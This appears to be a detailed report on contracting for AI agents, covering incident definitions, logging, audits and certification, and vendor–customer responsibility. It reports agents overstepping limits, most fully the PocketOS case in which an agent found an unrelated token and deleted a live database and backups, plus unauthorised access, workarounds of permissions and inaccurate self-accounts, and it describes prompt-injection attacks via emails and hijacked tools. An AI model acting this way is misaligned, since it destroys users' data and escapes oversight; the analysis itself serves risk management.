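The promise to process data only on instructions looks more useful to the customer. Under OpenAI's addendum, instructions can come through the tools within the service, which might include a message to an agent. If the manager had added "but nothing internal", the customer could argue that the agent processed data against an instruction. A court might not accept this argument, and it fails here anyway because the addendum covers only personal data and the price sheet contains none. The argument would be stronger if the agent had attached a list of other clients' names and phone numbers.

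A general duty of confidentiality, such as OneTrust's, would cover the price sheet, but the vendor breaches it only if the vendor, not the customer, made the disclosure. OpenAI's terms for Dots, its personal agents, and for related agent features make customers responsible for "content they share on your behalf". Under that clause, OpenAI could argue that the customer had disclosed its own price sheet.

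Under terms like OpenAI's, the vendor therefore probably broke none of its promises about data. Those promises protect the customer from a careless or dishonest vendor, but the harm here came from the agent's choice of attachment.

A promise about the agent's actions would have covered this case. *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), a guide from the law firm Mayer Brown, recommends a delegation of authority clause, which lists what an agent may and may not do for the customer. The vendor would also warrant that its service will stay materially within those limits. If the clause had barred the agent from sending internal prices outside the company, the vendor would have broken that warranty when the agent attached the sheet. A customer without such a clause has to rely on limits it sets itself, such as keeping price sheets out of any folder the agent can read.

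## What counts as a security incident

A company whose agent has sent its lowest price to a client may not find out until the client uses it in a negotiation. Vendors usually promise to notify a customer of unauthorised access to its data, either within a set time or "without undue delay". The customer can then change passwords, restore files and warn the people affected. It may also have a deadline to meet, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives companies 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data to a regulator. But the vendor has to notify the customer only if the event meets the contract's definition of a security incident. Sending the price probably doesn't, since the agent had permission both to read the price sheet and to email the client.

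### The definitions in use

Many vendors borrow their definition from the GDPR. As Microsoft's *GDPR Breach Notification* explains, a personal data breach is a breach of security that causes the "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. An event therefore counts only if a security failure causes one of these effects, though the effect can be accidental.

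Vendors tend to add their own limits. Microsoft's definition for its support and consulting services covers data only "while processed by Microsoft". A September 2025 version of Anthropic's data processing addendum covers only "a breach of Anthropic's security".

The duty to notify also depends on what the vendor knows, so a vendor that never notices a breach doesn't break its promise to report one. *What “72 Hours” Actually Commits Microsoft To* (Sharp, 2026) examines a clause under which Microsoft's duty begins when it "becomes aware" of a breach. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a similar clause from Perplexity.

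A customer with enough bargaining power can insist on a much wider definition. Britax, a maker of child car seats, has a supplier addendum that covers "any act, omission, or otherwise incident" that compromises or might compromise the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal data. The definition also includes complaints about the supplier's data security.

A 2014 US federal statute on the security of government agencies defines an incident as an event that jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. It also counts violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. NIST repeats this definition in SP 800-61, its guide to incident response.

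### Harm without an attacker

In its March 2026 reply to NIST's request for comments on agents, Anthropic (2026) argues that existing definitions miss a class of harm. An agent that nobody has attacked or misused may stay within its permissions, pursue the goal its user gave it, and still do something the user never meant to allow. The agent arguably has lawful authority, because the user granted the access. A test based on the state of data can also miss the harm, which may lie in what the agent did in the world.

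Anthropic found the same gap in NIST's other documents, which are written on the assumption that harm comes from an outside attacker or someone who deliberately misuses the system. NIST's draft guide to misuse leaves out accidental harm, and its taxonomy of attacks leaves out failures caused by design flaws. A draft of its guidance on generative AI listed badly specified goals as a risk, but NIST dropped that wording from the final version. All seven sample incidents in SP 800-61 begin with "an attacker", and its detection advice focuses on signs such as stolen credentials and malware.

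Anthropic admits that no definition can settle every case in advance, because whether an action was a failure often depends on the user's intent and on what happened next. It asks NIST for a shared vocabulary so that companies can describe such events precisely enough to compare them. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Microsoft also told NIST that the federal definition doesn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, and they list both companies among those asking for updated definitions.

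This argument is strong against SP 800-61's examples but weaker against the statute. Anthropic quotes only the part of the statute about lawful authority. The other part covers violations of security policy, so it would apply to an agent that deletes live data against a company's written policy, even if the agent's credential allows the deletion. However, most business customers rely on their contract's definition, which may be worded quite differently.

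### Three examples under a contract

Anthropic gives three examples of such harm, which come out differently under Microsoft's definition.

In one case, a user asks an agent to delete the last month's emails "and all emails from a specific person". The user wants to delete only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. The agent's reading is at least as natural as the user's. If Microsoft hosts the mailbox, the agent has accidentally destroyed data in Microsoft's care, which is one of the listed effects. A breach of security is harder to show, since the user allowed the deletion and no safeguard failed. European data protection authorities count accidental deletion as a breach in their guidelines, so the customer could argue that this was one. But a vendor that reads its own contract narrowly could decide that it owes no notice.

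In another, an agent without access to email finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation, which it has permission to edit. The customer's best argument is that it withheld email to stop the agent from contacting people, so the agent got round a security measure. This would be convincing if the customer had written down that purpose. If the customer had just never connected the agent to email, there was no security measure to breach. Even if there was a breach, the customer would have little reason to want a notice unless the message disclosed something confidential.

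The last example is the hardest to classify. A company bars an agent from its personnel system, but the agent works out employees' salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters in shared storage. It has permission to read all of these documents, and it doesn't destroy or alter anything. If it then tells a colleague what someone earns, the company could call that an unauthorised disclosure. If it only uses the figures in its own work, none of the listed effects has occurred.

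Microsoft's definition includes accidents, so it covers more than the federal phrase "without lawful authority" would suggest. The words "breach of security" are likely to exclude these events. Anthropic's definition is even narrower because it requires a breach of Anthropic's own security, so the gap Anthropic pointed out to NIST also existed in its own addendum.

Britax's wording would close much of the gap. Working out salaries compromises the confidentiality of personal data, whether or not anyone breached security. The deleted emails are a less clear fit, because the relevant part of Britax's definition mentions confidentiality and integrity but not availability.

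### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 (April 24, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*), an agent destroyed the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for running car rental businesses. PocketOS and its cloud provider both published accounts, so the event is unusually easy to check against the definitions.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2026), it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. Instead of asking for help, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched the code for a token that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, according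 to bubbles.town, but the token could also delete live data.

The agent then sent a single command. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane (lifeof_jer), wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the command deleted the database and its attached backups in nine seconds. The resulting crisis lasted about 30 hours.

Railway had promised that customers who deleted a volume through its dashboard could undo the deletion within 48 hours. Deletions that a program requested through the API had no such window, and Railway's documentation warned that they were immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab wrote for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request "was authenticated" and that the API treated it like a command from any other program.

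Nobody has to rely on these companies' actual contracts to see how much the choice of definition matters:

| Definition | Does the deletion count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US federal statute | Disputed | PocketOS lost access to its data, but the token was valid. A written policy against such deletions would settle it. |
| Microsoft's wording, applied to Railway | Arguably | Railway held the data and the loss was an accident. The dispute would be over whether a token with excessive powers amounts to a breach of security. |
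| Anthropic's wording, applied to Anthropic | No | The agent used PocketOS's token on Railway's servers, so Anthropic's own security did not fail. |
| Britax's wording, applied to Railway | Probably, if the database held personal data | The definition covers any act that compromises such data. |

If Cursor used wording like Anthropic's, it would owe no notice either, so neither company behind the agent that deleted the database would have had to tell anyone. But PocketOS holds data for its own customers, the rental businesses. If it had given them a promise like Microsoft's, it would probably have had to notify them, because the lost data was in its care and it had left a powerful token in its code.

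Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). It also changed the API so that customers can undo any deletion for 48 hours, and it now delays deleting backups in the same way. The token had Railway's widest level of access because, Abdelwahab concedes, the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway said it would review that process. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the event.

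### Whether such events should count

The deletion could be seen as a product defect that had little to do with security. Eleven days earlier, a person had deleted the wrong Railway volume and lost a company's live data. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee said the command had no grace period. An undo window would have helped both customers, whether a person or an agent made the mistake.

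Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It defines a security failure as a loss of the agent system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, for instance because an attacker has changed what the agent is trying to do. Safety failures harm users or society through the way a company has implemented AI. The PocketOS deletion fits neither category well, because the agent kept working normally and the damage was to a database outside it.

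"Defect" describes the cause accurately, but it is a poor reason to withhold a notice. A vendor can fix a defect in its next release without telling the customers whose data the defect has already destroyed. Those customers need to know what they have lost and whether the agent might destroy more data, just as they would after a break-in. Contracts based on the GDPR already cover accidental destruction, so excluding every event without an attacker would remove existing protection.

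Another response is to keep the existing definitions and read "authorised" to mean what the customer authorised rather than what the credential allowed. On this reading, the PocketOS deletion was unauthorised, because nobody had asked for it and the token was for managing domains. The news report in the AI Incident Database calls the command "unauthorized", though Railway is also right that it was authenticated. Companies could adopt this reading without waiting for NIST to rewrite its definitions.

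A court might not accept it, however. In 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence plate database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he had valid access to the database. That case concerned a computer crime statute, and a court could read a contract differently, but a customer would do better to write its preferred meaning into the definition. The vendor also needs a way to know what the customer authorised. With task-scoped authority, the vendor's system records what each task permits and can compare the agent's actions with that record, whereas an ordinary credential shows the vendor only that a request is valid.

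A wide definition could also send customers too many notices. An agent that handles thousands of refunds will make small mistakes every week, and staff who get a notice about each one will probably stop reading them, much as people stop reading approval requests. But companies would want to be told about serious cases, which keep occurring. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, although Cyera sells products to prevent such damage. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

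The risk of too many notices is a good reason to set a threshold, but not to exclude authorised agents altogether. Under the GDPR, for example, a company need not report a breach to the regulator if it is unlikely to put people at risk. A contract could require immediate notice when an agent acts outside its task and destroys data, sends confidential data outside the company or commits the company's money. Lesser mistakes could go into a log or a monthly summary.

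Without such a change, the promise to notify covers events involving agents only when there is a breach of security in the ordinary sense. The vendor must report an attacker's use of prompt injection to steal records as it would any other theft, but the promise may not require it to report that an authorised agent destroyed the same records by mistake.

### How a customer would know

Even a good definition does not help if nobody notices the incident. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. Such access fits even the federal phrase "without lawful authority", yet one of the incidents went undetected for months. A duty that begins when the vendor "becomes aware" would not have helped the affected organisation during that time.

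Harm by an authorised agent is harder to detect because the access log looks legitimate, as it did with the procurement agent. A record of the PocketOS deletion would show a valid command, but not that the agent's task was in the test environment. The customer therefore needs a decision log, which records what the agent did, on whose authority, and what inputs it used. For the deletion, this log would contain the original task, the mismatched credential, the search for a token, the command and Railway's response.

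Anthropic argues that the harness is the natural place to keep such records, because every action passes through it. But the harness may record only that it sent a command, while the system that receives the command records its effect. In the PocketOS case, the customer needed the agent's session to learn why the agent chose the deletion, and needed Railway to learn what had happened to the volume and its backups.

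After the deletion, Crane's agent wrote a list of the safety rules it had violated, which Crane called a confession. A language model composes such an account of its actions from the text in its context, and the account can be wrong. A month later, another Railway customer reported that Railway's own agent said it had erased a volume and created a new one. In danniel-porto (2026), *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", so the system had never carried them out. If so, the customer reported an incident that hadn't happened. An agent could also fail to mention a real incident.

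Logs are better evidence, but they can be hard to read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that agents produce long chains of reasoning and take in large amounts of context, so their logs become enormous. Much of the content is repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. Tools may also run outside the system that monitors the agent, which leaves gaps in the record. An investigator may have to search thousands of lines of plausible reasoning for the step where the agent misunderstood its task.

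The agencies recommend that developers record tool use and its results in human-readable form and keep a single log of all exchanges between agents. They also recommend denying agents write access to the logs and requiring human approval to delete any entry. These measures rely on ordinary code, so a vendor can promise them with some confidence. It is less clear how to record why an agent acted. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST has asked industry how agents could keep verifiable, tamper-proof logs of both their actions and their intent.

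A customer may also have to pay extra for the logs it needs as evidence, or at least ask for them. The agencies want comprehensive logging switched on by default, but vendors have often treated logs as a premium feature. In 2023, the US State Department was able to discover that hackers were reading officials' email because it had bought a Microsoft plan with more detailed logs. Customers on cheaper plans didn't have those logs. After criticism, Microsoft began to include more of them at no extra cost.

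Agent products could repeat this pattern. Anthropic, for example, stores Claude Code transcripts for six years, but only for customers that use its compliance interface. CISA asks signers of its pledge to give customers evidence of intrusions, and a vendor could do that without recording what an authorised agent did. A buyer should therefore check whether its plan includes a log of each tool call and the inputs behind it, and how long the vendor keeps that log. It should check before deploying an agent, because logging switched on after a deletion will not show what the agent did.

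## Audits, certificates and notice of changes

Logs help a customer investigate an agent it already uses. Most customers rely on outside auditors to judge a vendor before buying, and ask for a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or both. The auditors do real checks, but mostly of the vendor's organisation, so these documents contain little evidence of how an agent behaves when someone tries to mislead it.

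For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an auditor tests a vendor's controls over a period of time. These controls can cover five areas, which EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria* lists as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the vendor chooses which of the others to include.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside certification body checks that a company has a working system for identifying risks, choosing controls and reviewing the results. The certificate lists the parts of the company it covers, but it does not certify any product. It lasts three years, and the certification body does a smaller audit in each year between full audits.

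### Why a certified vendor's agent may be easy to mislead

Suppose a vendor of refund agents has two engineers approve every change to its code, removes departing employees' access within a day, and hires a firm to attack its servers once a year. An auditor samples 25 code changes, finds two approvals for each, and reports no exceptions. That same month, a fraudster emails a customer's support inbox with a hidden instruction to refund an order that never existed, and the agent pays. None of the audited controls failed, because the engineers had approved the code, no former employee logged in, and nobody broke into a server.

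The vendor's ISO 27001 certificate can be just as accurate. The standard lets managers accept a risk once they have assessed it. This vendor may have listed prompt injection as a risk, noted that no complete remedy exists, and accepted the risk that remained after its other precautions. The certification body checks whether the vendor followed its procedure for such decisions, not whether the agent is hard to fool.

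SOC 2 can cover more of an agent than this example suggests, because the auditor tests whatever controls the vendor describes. If ordinary code blocks refunds above the customer's limit, the auditor can request a refund above the limit, see it fail, and check who can change the limit. This test works as well for an agent as for any other payment system. Processing integrity is the most relevant optional area, because AICPA's criteria cover whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. A customer buying an agent that moves money should check whether the report includes this area.

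Sampling works less well for testing the model's own resistance to manipulation, because attackers will look for attacks outside the sample.

Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has proposed changes to its criteria, and KPMG expects them to cover AI. For now, the vendor largely decides how much of its agent the report covers. The promise to provide audit evidence therefore holds only partly for agents. The evidence is still sound for the vendor's organisation and for controls in ordinary code, but it doesn't cover the model's decisions.

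### What developers disclose about their agents

A customer might hope to fill this gap with the developer's own test results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts how many developers publish any.

They began with 95 candidates suggested by AI research tools and kept the 30 that met their criteria at the end of 2025. Each agent had to work with little supervision, pursue broad goals, change things outside itself and handle varied tasks. It also had to be popular or come from a large or prominent developer. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and suited to general work rather than a single task such as processing invoices. The final list has 12 chat assistants with tools, five agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 enterprise platforms where companies set up agents for their own workflows.

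Seven researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total, from public documents, websites and demonstrations. Each researcher handled the same fields for every agent, which kept the standard consistent, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. The researchers did not test the agents.

| What the Index found | Agents |
|---|---|
| No published internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
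| No information about outside testing | 23 of 30 |
| Published safety evaluations of the agent itself, among the most autonomous | 4 of 13 |
| Known incidents or reported security concerns | 8 of 30 |
| No documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | 5 of 30 |

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists only four autonomous agents with their own published evaluations: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also make the underlying model. Other developers can cite the model maker's tests, but those tests don't cover the tools, memory and permissions the developer has added.

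Compliance standards were far easier to find than safety results, and the gap was widest for enterprise platforms. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66% of the safety fields on these platforms, versus 44% for chat assistants.

HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer service software, is typical. Its Breeze platform lets a business create agents by filling in templates. Actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically, such as when a record changes, can run without it. HubSpot has a SOC 2 report and names the firm that did its penetration test, but doesn't publish the test's methods or results. The Index also found no documented way to stop a running Breeze agent. This doesn't prove that Breeze is unsafe, and its agents work mainly with the customer's internal databases and tools, which limits the damage they can do elsewhere.

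The figures measure what developers publish, which may be much less than what they test. Many vendors show test reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but just 23% responded, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. The researchers read documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed some in other languages.

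The incident count should also be interpreted with care, because researchers probably find more flaws in products they examine more closely. ChatGPT and Claude Code are among the eight agents with known incidents or concerns, yet they also have some of the fullest safety documentation.

The Index has no later edition, and its website still reports findings as of December 31, 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since published more results on prompt injection, so the leading developers may now do better. Nobody seems to have repeated the count for enterprise platforms, where it would be most useful to business customers.

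### When the agent changes after the audit

Even a thorough test of an agent goes out of date. OneTrust's SOC 2 report covers the year to April 2026, so a customer who reads it in December relies on evidence that is more than seven months old. Vendors often cover this gap with a bridge letter, in which management, not the auditor, states that nothing material has changed. Conventional software has the same problem on a smaller scale. *AI Trust OS* (2026) points out that an infrastructure change can make audit evidence inaccurate before the auditor receives it.

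The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a startup that certifies and insures agents. Its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, suggests reassessing an agent when its model, instructions, tools, permissions or memory change, or when new threats appear. It recommends retesting only what a change could have affected, which is cheaper than repeating the whole audit but depends on someone noticing the change.

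A new model is the most obvious change. Almost all the agents in the Index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so one release can alter many products at once. A newer model may resist attacks better but use its tools differently, and tests of the old model won't show the difference.

Model developers give customers some protection against unexpected changes. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and stated that a dated version of a model does not change. OpenAI advised customers to keep important software on a dated version until they chose another. Microsoft let Azure customers choose whether to move automatically to each new default version, to move automatically only when their current version expired, or never to move automatically. If they chose the last option, their software stopped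 working when Microsoft retired the model.

These terms mainly help the company that calls the model, which is often the agent's vendor, not its customer. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, selects the model automatically. A vendor that gets 60 days' notice of a model's retirement may not notify its own customers at all. The vendor can also change the agent overnight while keeping the same model, by rewriting the agent's standing instructions or changing its harness.

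Pinning an agent to one model version can also make it less secure over time. The customer keeps the behaviour it tested, but attackers get better models, and Google DeepMind's experiments showed how much more vulnerable that can make an unchanged target. Customers therefore benefit more from enough notice to test the new model and some choice over when to switch than from a permanent right to the old one.

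AIUC's list also includes the agent's memory, but a vendor can't commission a new assessment every time an agent saves a note. A more practical approach is to test the agent with misleading notes already in its memory, and to repeat the test when the vendor changes how memory works, for instance by letting users share notes.

Tools that run on another company's servers are the hardest to track. Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Suppose a company approves a currency converter after checking that it returns only exchange rates. A month later, someone takes over the converter's server and adds an instruction to each answer for the agent to include the company's bank details in its next request. The agent's behaviour may change even though neither the vendor nor the customer has altered anything.

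Something similar has happened with a tool that users installed on their own machines. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an unofficial MCP tool for sending email through the Postmark service had worked normally for more than a dozen versions, then begun copying every message to an outside address. A company that installs a tool can keep the version it has checked, but with a remotely hosted tool it has to accept whatever the server runs that day.

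An agent's software can check for changes in a tool's description, but the hijacked converter would pass this check because only its answers have changed. A limit on what the agent may send to each tool would still protect the bank details.

### Evidence designed for AI

Several schemes are meant to supply evidence that SOC 2 lacks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages AI. AIUC sells AIUC-1, a certificate for a particular agent. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit, runs STAR, a public register of vendors' security controls that now includes AI. NIST is planning its overlays. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes a method for checking AI systems continuously. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

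| Scheme | What it examines | How often | Who examines, and who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays for agents | Nothing directly; they would list controls to adopt | Not applicable | NIST doesn't examine vendors | Proposed, with no draft |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages AI | Every three years, with annual checks | A certification body, paid by the vendor | In use |
| AIUC-1 | The agent's controls and its behaviour under attack | Controls yearly, behaviour quarterly | AIUC and an auditor, paid by the vendor | In use; latest version July 2026 |
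| STAR for AI | The vendor's controls for AI | Depends on the type of listing | The vendor itself, or an auditor it pays | In use; shows AIUC-1 certificates since June 2026 |
| TAIP | Evidence for each claim an organisation makes about its AI | On a schedule or after a change | The organisation's own auditors or software | Research proposal |

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same main limitation as ISO 27001. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit that first reviews documents and design, then checks whether the management system works in practice. An auditor may learn that the vendor has a sensible process for testing its agents, but not how any particular agent performed. The certificate is most useful as evidence that somebody at the vendor is responsible for AI risks and reviews them regularly.

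NIST's overlays for agents could eventually help auditors, who would no longer have to accept each vendor's idea of suitable controls. But a vendor could follow the overlays and still have an agent that is easy to mislead, unless they include tests of behaviour or strict limits on what the agent can do.

### What an AIUC-1 certificate shows

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what a customer wants to know. Its July 2026 version has 51 active requirements in areas such as security, reliability and data. These include having an outside party test, at least every three months, whether attackers can manipulate the agent and whether it makes unauthorised tool calls. Schellman, an auditing firm that works with AIUC, says certification involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents.

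AIUC illustrates the approach with a refund agent. The vendor shows that its software allows only approved tools, limits the size or number of transactions, and records each tool call. A tester then tries to make the agent act outside those limits. The report gives the standard for passing, any failures, the repairs and the results of a retest. An auditor who inspected only the vendor's code approvals would not have run this test.

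The certificate is less informative than the tests behind it. The published requirements set no maximum rate of successful attacks, so two certified agents may differ greatly in how easily an attacker can fool them. The requirements also make some useful safeguards optional, including human approval for sensitive actions, tamper-evident logs and monitoring of tool definitions for unauthorised changes. A customer that needs one of these has to check for it separately.

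AIUC-1 also deals only partly with change. The vendor must name someone to approve a new model or a material change to the agent's instructions, and must test such changes before release. This improves on an annual audit, but the vendor doesn't have to tell customers about the change, and a model introduced the day after a quarterly test could run for almost three months before an outside tester tests it.

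A more basic objection is that AIUC has too many roles. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Sigman (2026), a manager at Schellman, explains in *What is AIUC-1?* that AIUC's team also helps the vendor fix any gaps and then tests the result. The whole assessment typically takes four to eight weeks.

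Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. That gives them some reason to be strict, but only about losses that their policies cover, and AIUC would lose nothing if a leaked price sheet never led to a claim.

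SOC 2 has a milder form of the problem. Vendors choose and pay their auditors there too, but AICPA, which writes the criteria, doesn't sell the audits. In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026) that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). AICPA's involvement may bring more scrutiny, and one package covering both the organisation and the agent would suit many buyers. But the joint certification won't remove the conflict of interest if AIUC continues to run the tests and issue the certificates.

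The Cloud Security Alliance isn't a fully independent check on AIUC-1 either, because it contributed to the standard. Its STAR register makes certificates easier to find, but a mark there doesn't involve any new testing. STAR also accepts self-assessments from some vendors, so a listing alone doesn't show that an outsider has examined anything.

Vendors of business agents have begun to adopt AIUC-1. On November 18, 2026, the accounting software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Customers should find out which agent, model version, tools and data such a certificate covers. Zeltser warns that the vendor decides which agent to submit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well as the certificate.

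AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a bank has configured an agent properly. A certified refund agent with a $50 limit may become much more dangerous if a customer raises the limit to $50,000 or connects the agent to a new payment system. The customer would need to test its own version of the agent, whatever certificates the vendor holds.

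### Checking continuously

If agents change too often for annual or even quarterly tests, auditors could automate some of the checks. TAIP starts with a claim, such as "the agent sends no confidential files outside the company". An auditor divides the claim into specific objectives, decides what evidence would show that each is met, and sets the thresholds for passing. Software collects the evidence, compares it with the thresholds, and combines the results into a pass or fail for the whole claim. It repeats this on a schedule or whenever a specified event occurs.

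Lupo and colleagues searched almost 21,000 records, found 13 existing frameworks for auditing AI, and judged that none was ready for this kind of continuous use. Most relied on documents and checklists. A few collected technical evidence automatically but had no standard for deciding whether it was good enough. TAIP reached the required level, but on a scale written by its own designers. They illustrate the method by applying one of the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The example makes the procedure clearer but is weak evidence that it would catch real failures.

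Other proposals focus on what should trigger a check. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes listing everything an agent depends on and running checks after any change to the agent's model, data sources, permissions or tool interfaces. These include sample tasks and technical checks, such as whether the agent can still reach its tools. They are meant to detect failures early, not to prove that an open-ended agent always behaves correctly. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) builds on TAIP for agents that review software, and proposes recalculating the verdict when the policy or model changes or evidence expires.

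Continuous checks can detect only what appears in the evidence they collect. Existing compliance software, such as Vanta and Drata, regularly reads the settings of a company's cloud and login systems. It could confirm every hour that encryption is on and that staff use two-factor login, but those settings would not show that a new model obeys instructions in emails more readily than the last one did. To find that out, the vendor would have to run attacks against the agent.

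A vendor could now promise to test a new model against the old one before making the change. It would run the same attacks and ordinary tasks on both versions, add some new attacks, and give customers both sets of results in time to object or run their own tests. The results could show that the agent has become worse, though they wouldn't prove that it is secure. The vendor controls when the model changes, so it can keep this promise even though it can't promise how the model will behave.

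The maker of a remotely hosted tool can change it without triggering any check, so the vendor would have to test the tool's answers on a schedule, or run its own copy and approve each update.

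## Who is responsible, and who pays

Testing will miss some failures, so vendors and customers also have to settle who must prevent harm and who bears the loss when it happens. Cloud vendors divide security duties with their customers under an arrangement called shared responsibility. Who pays depends on contracts, the law and insurance, and a customer that does its whole share may still bear the loss.

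### How vendors divide the work

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* distinguishes security "of" the cloud, which is AWS's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. AWS protects its buildings, its hardware and the software that runs its services. The customer's responsibilities depend on the service it uses. On a basic virtual server, the customer patches the operating system and configures the firewall. With S3, a storage service, AWS runs the operating system, and the customer mainly classifies its data, chooses encryption options and sets permissions.

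SoftwareOne (2026), which helps companies buy and manage software, says this arrangement took years to settle and that early cloud incidents led to disputes over who was responsible. It works now because both sides know what they are responsible for. Agents make responsibility unclear again because one agent can span several layers. For example, a company may deploy an agent in its Microsoft 365 account but depend on Microsoft's tools to govern it.

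OpenAI's guide for security chiefs divides the duties according to who runs the agent:

| Duty | The customer runs the agent | The provider runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Provider | Provider |
| Securing the software and servers the agent runs on | Customer | Mostly the provider |
| Protecting the agent's credentials | Customer | Provider, if its platform stores or supplies them |
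| Choosing the agent's data, applications and authority | Customer | Customer |
| Deciding when a person must approve an action | Customer | Customer |

In many arrangements, the provider runs some parts of the system and the customer runs others. If a provider's agent reaches a company's files through a connector on the company's own servers, the company is still responsible for that connector. OpenAI also holds that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome", so a customer is still responsible for the results even when the provider does most of the work.

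Microsoft divides an AI product into the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. Much as with OpenAI, security duties generally fall to whoever performs the task. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* is more specific about the vendor's duties. For Copilot, Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the whole application, including model updates, plugin control, and safety systems. Customers manage access, train their staff, and make sure someone reviews the output and uses it appropriately.

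That last duty suits an assistant that drafts a report, but an agent's output may be a payment, which a later review can't prevent.

Neither company clearly says who is responsible when the model makes a bad decision even though the vendor's systems worked and the customer's settings were sensible. AWS comes a little closer, listing the AI models and agents among the things it must protect in its documentation for Security Agent, a product that tests customers' software for weaknesses. But a duty to protect a model from tampering doesn't cover the quality of its decisions.

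### Who should carry the burden

Customers decide how much damage an agent can do. A company that buys an invoice agent chooses the accounts it can use and the amounts it can pay, and the vendor often can't tell a reckless setting from a sensible one. Oracle, which sells business software with agents, argues that many practical risks come from what the agent is allowed to do, not just from the model, and cites a deletion that sounds like the PocketOS case. If vendors paid for every loss caused by a customer's settings, they would have to charge careful customers for other customers' mistakes.

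But customers can't inspect or repair the model. A customer that notices its agent confusing two suppliers can only restrict the agent or stop using it. The vendor can compare failures across many customers and improve the product for all of them. The vendor may also change the agent's behaviour by accident.

*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy chief information security officer. Anthropic had an agent that helped staff respond to security incidents. In November 2025, the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident, the agent found the root cause before any human arrived. It then asked another agent to write a fix, which nobody had told it to do. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

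The upgrade alone produced behaviour the people running the agent had not foreseen, and most customers know far less about the model than Anthropic's staff do. This supports moving more responsibility to vendors. But the limits on the agent's access still worked, and in most companies the customer would have set those limits. Clinton advises basing them on the harm an agent could do, not on what today's model seems able to do.

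A fair division would probably make customers pay when they give an agent permissions it doesn't need, and vendors pay when their own checks fail. An agent can also make mistakes while acting within sensible limits, such as paying the wrong one of two approved suppliers. There is a reasonable case for splitting those losses, since the vendor can make such mistakes rarer and the customer chose to automate the job, but standard contracts rarely split them.

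### A study of terms for coding tools

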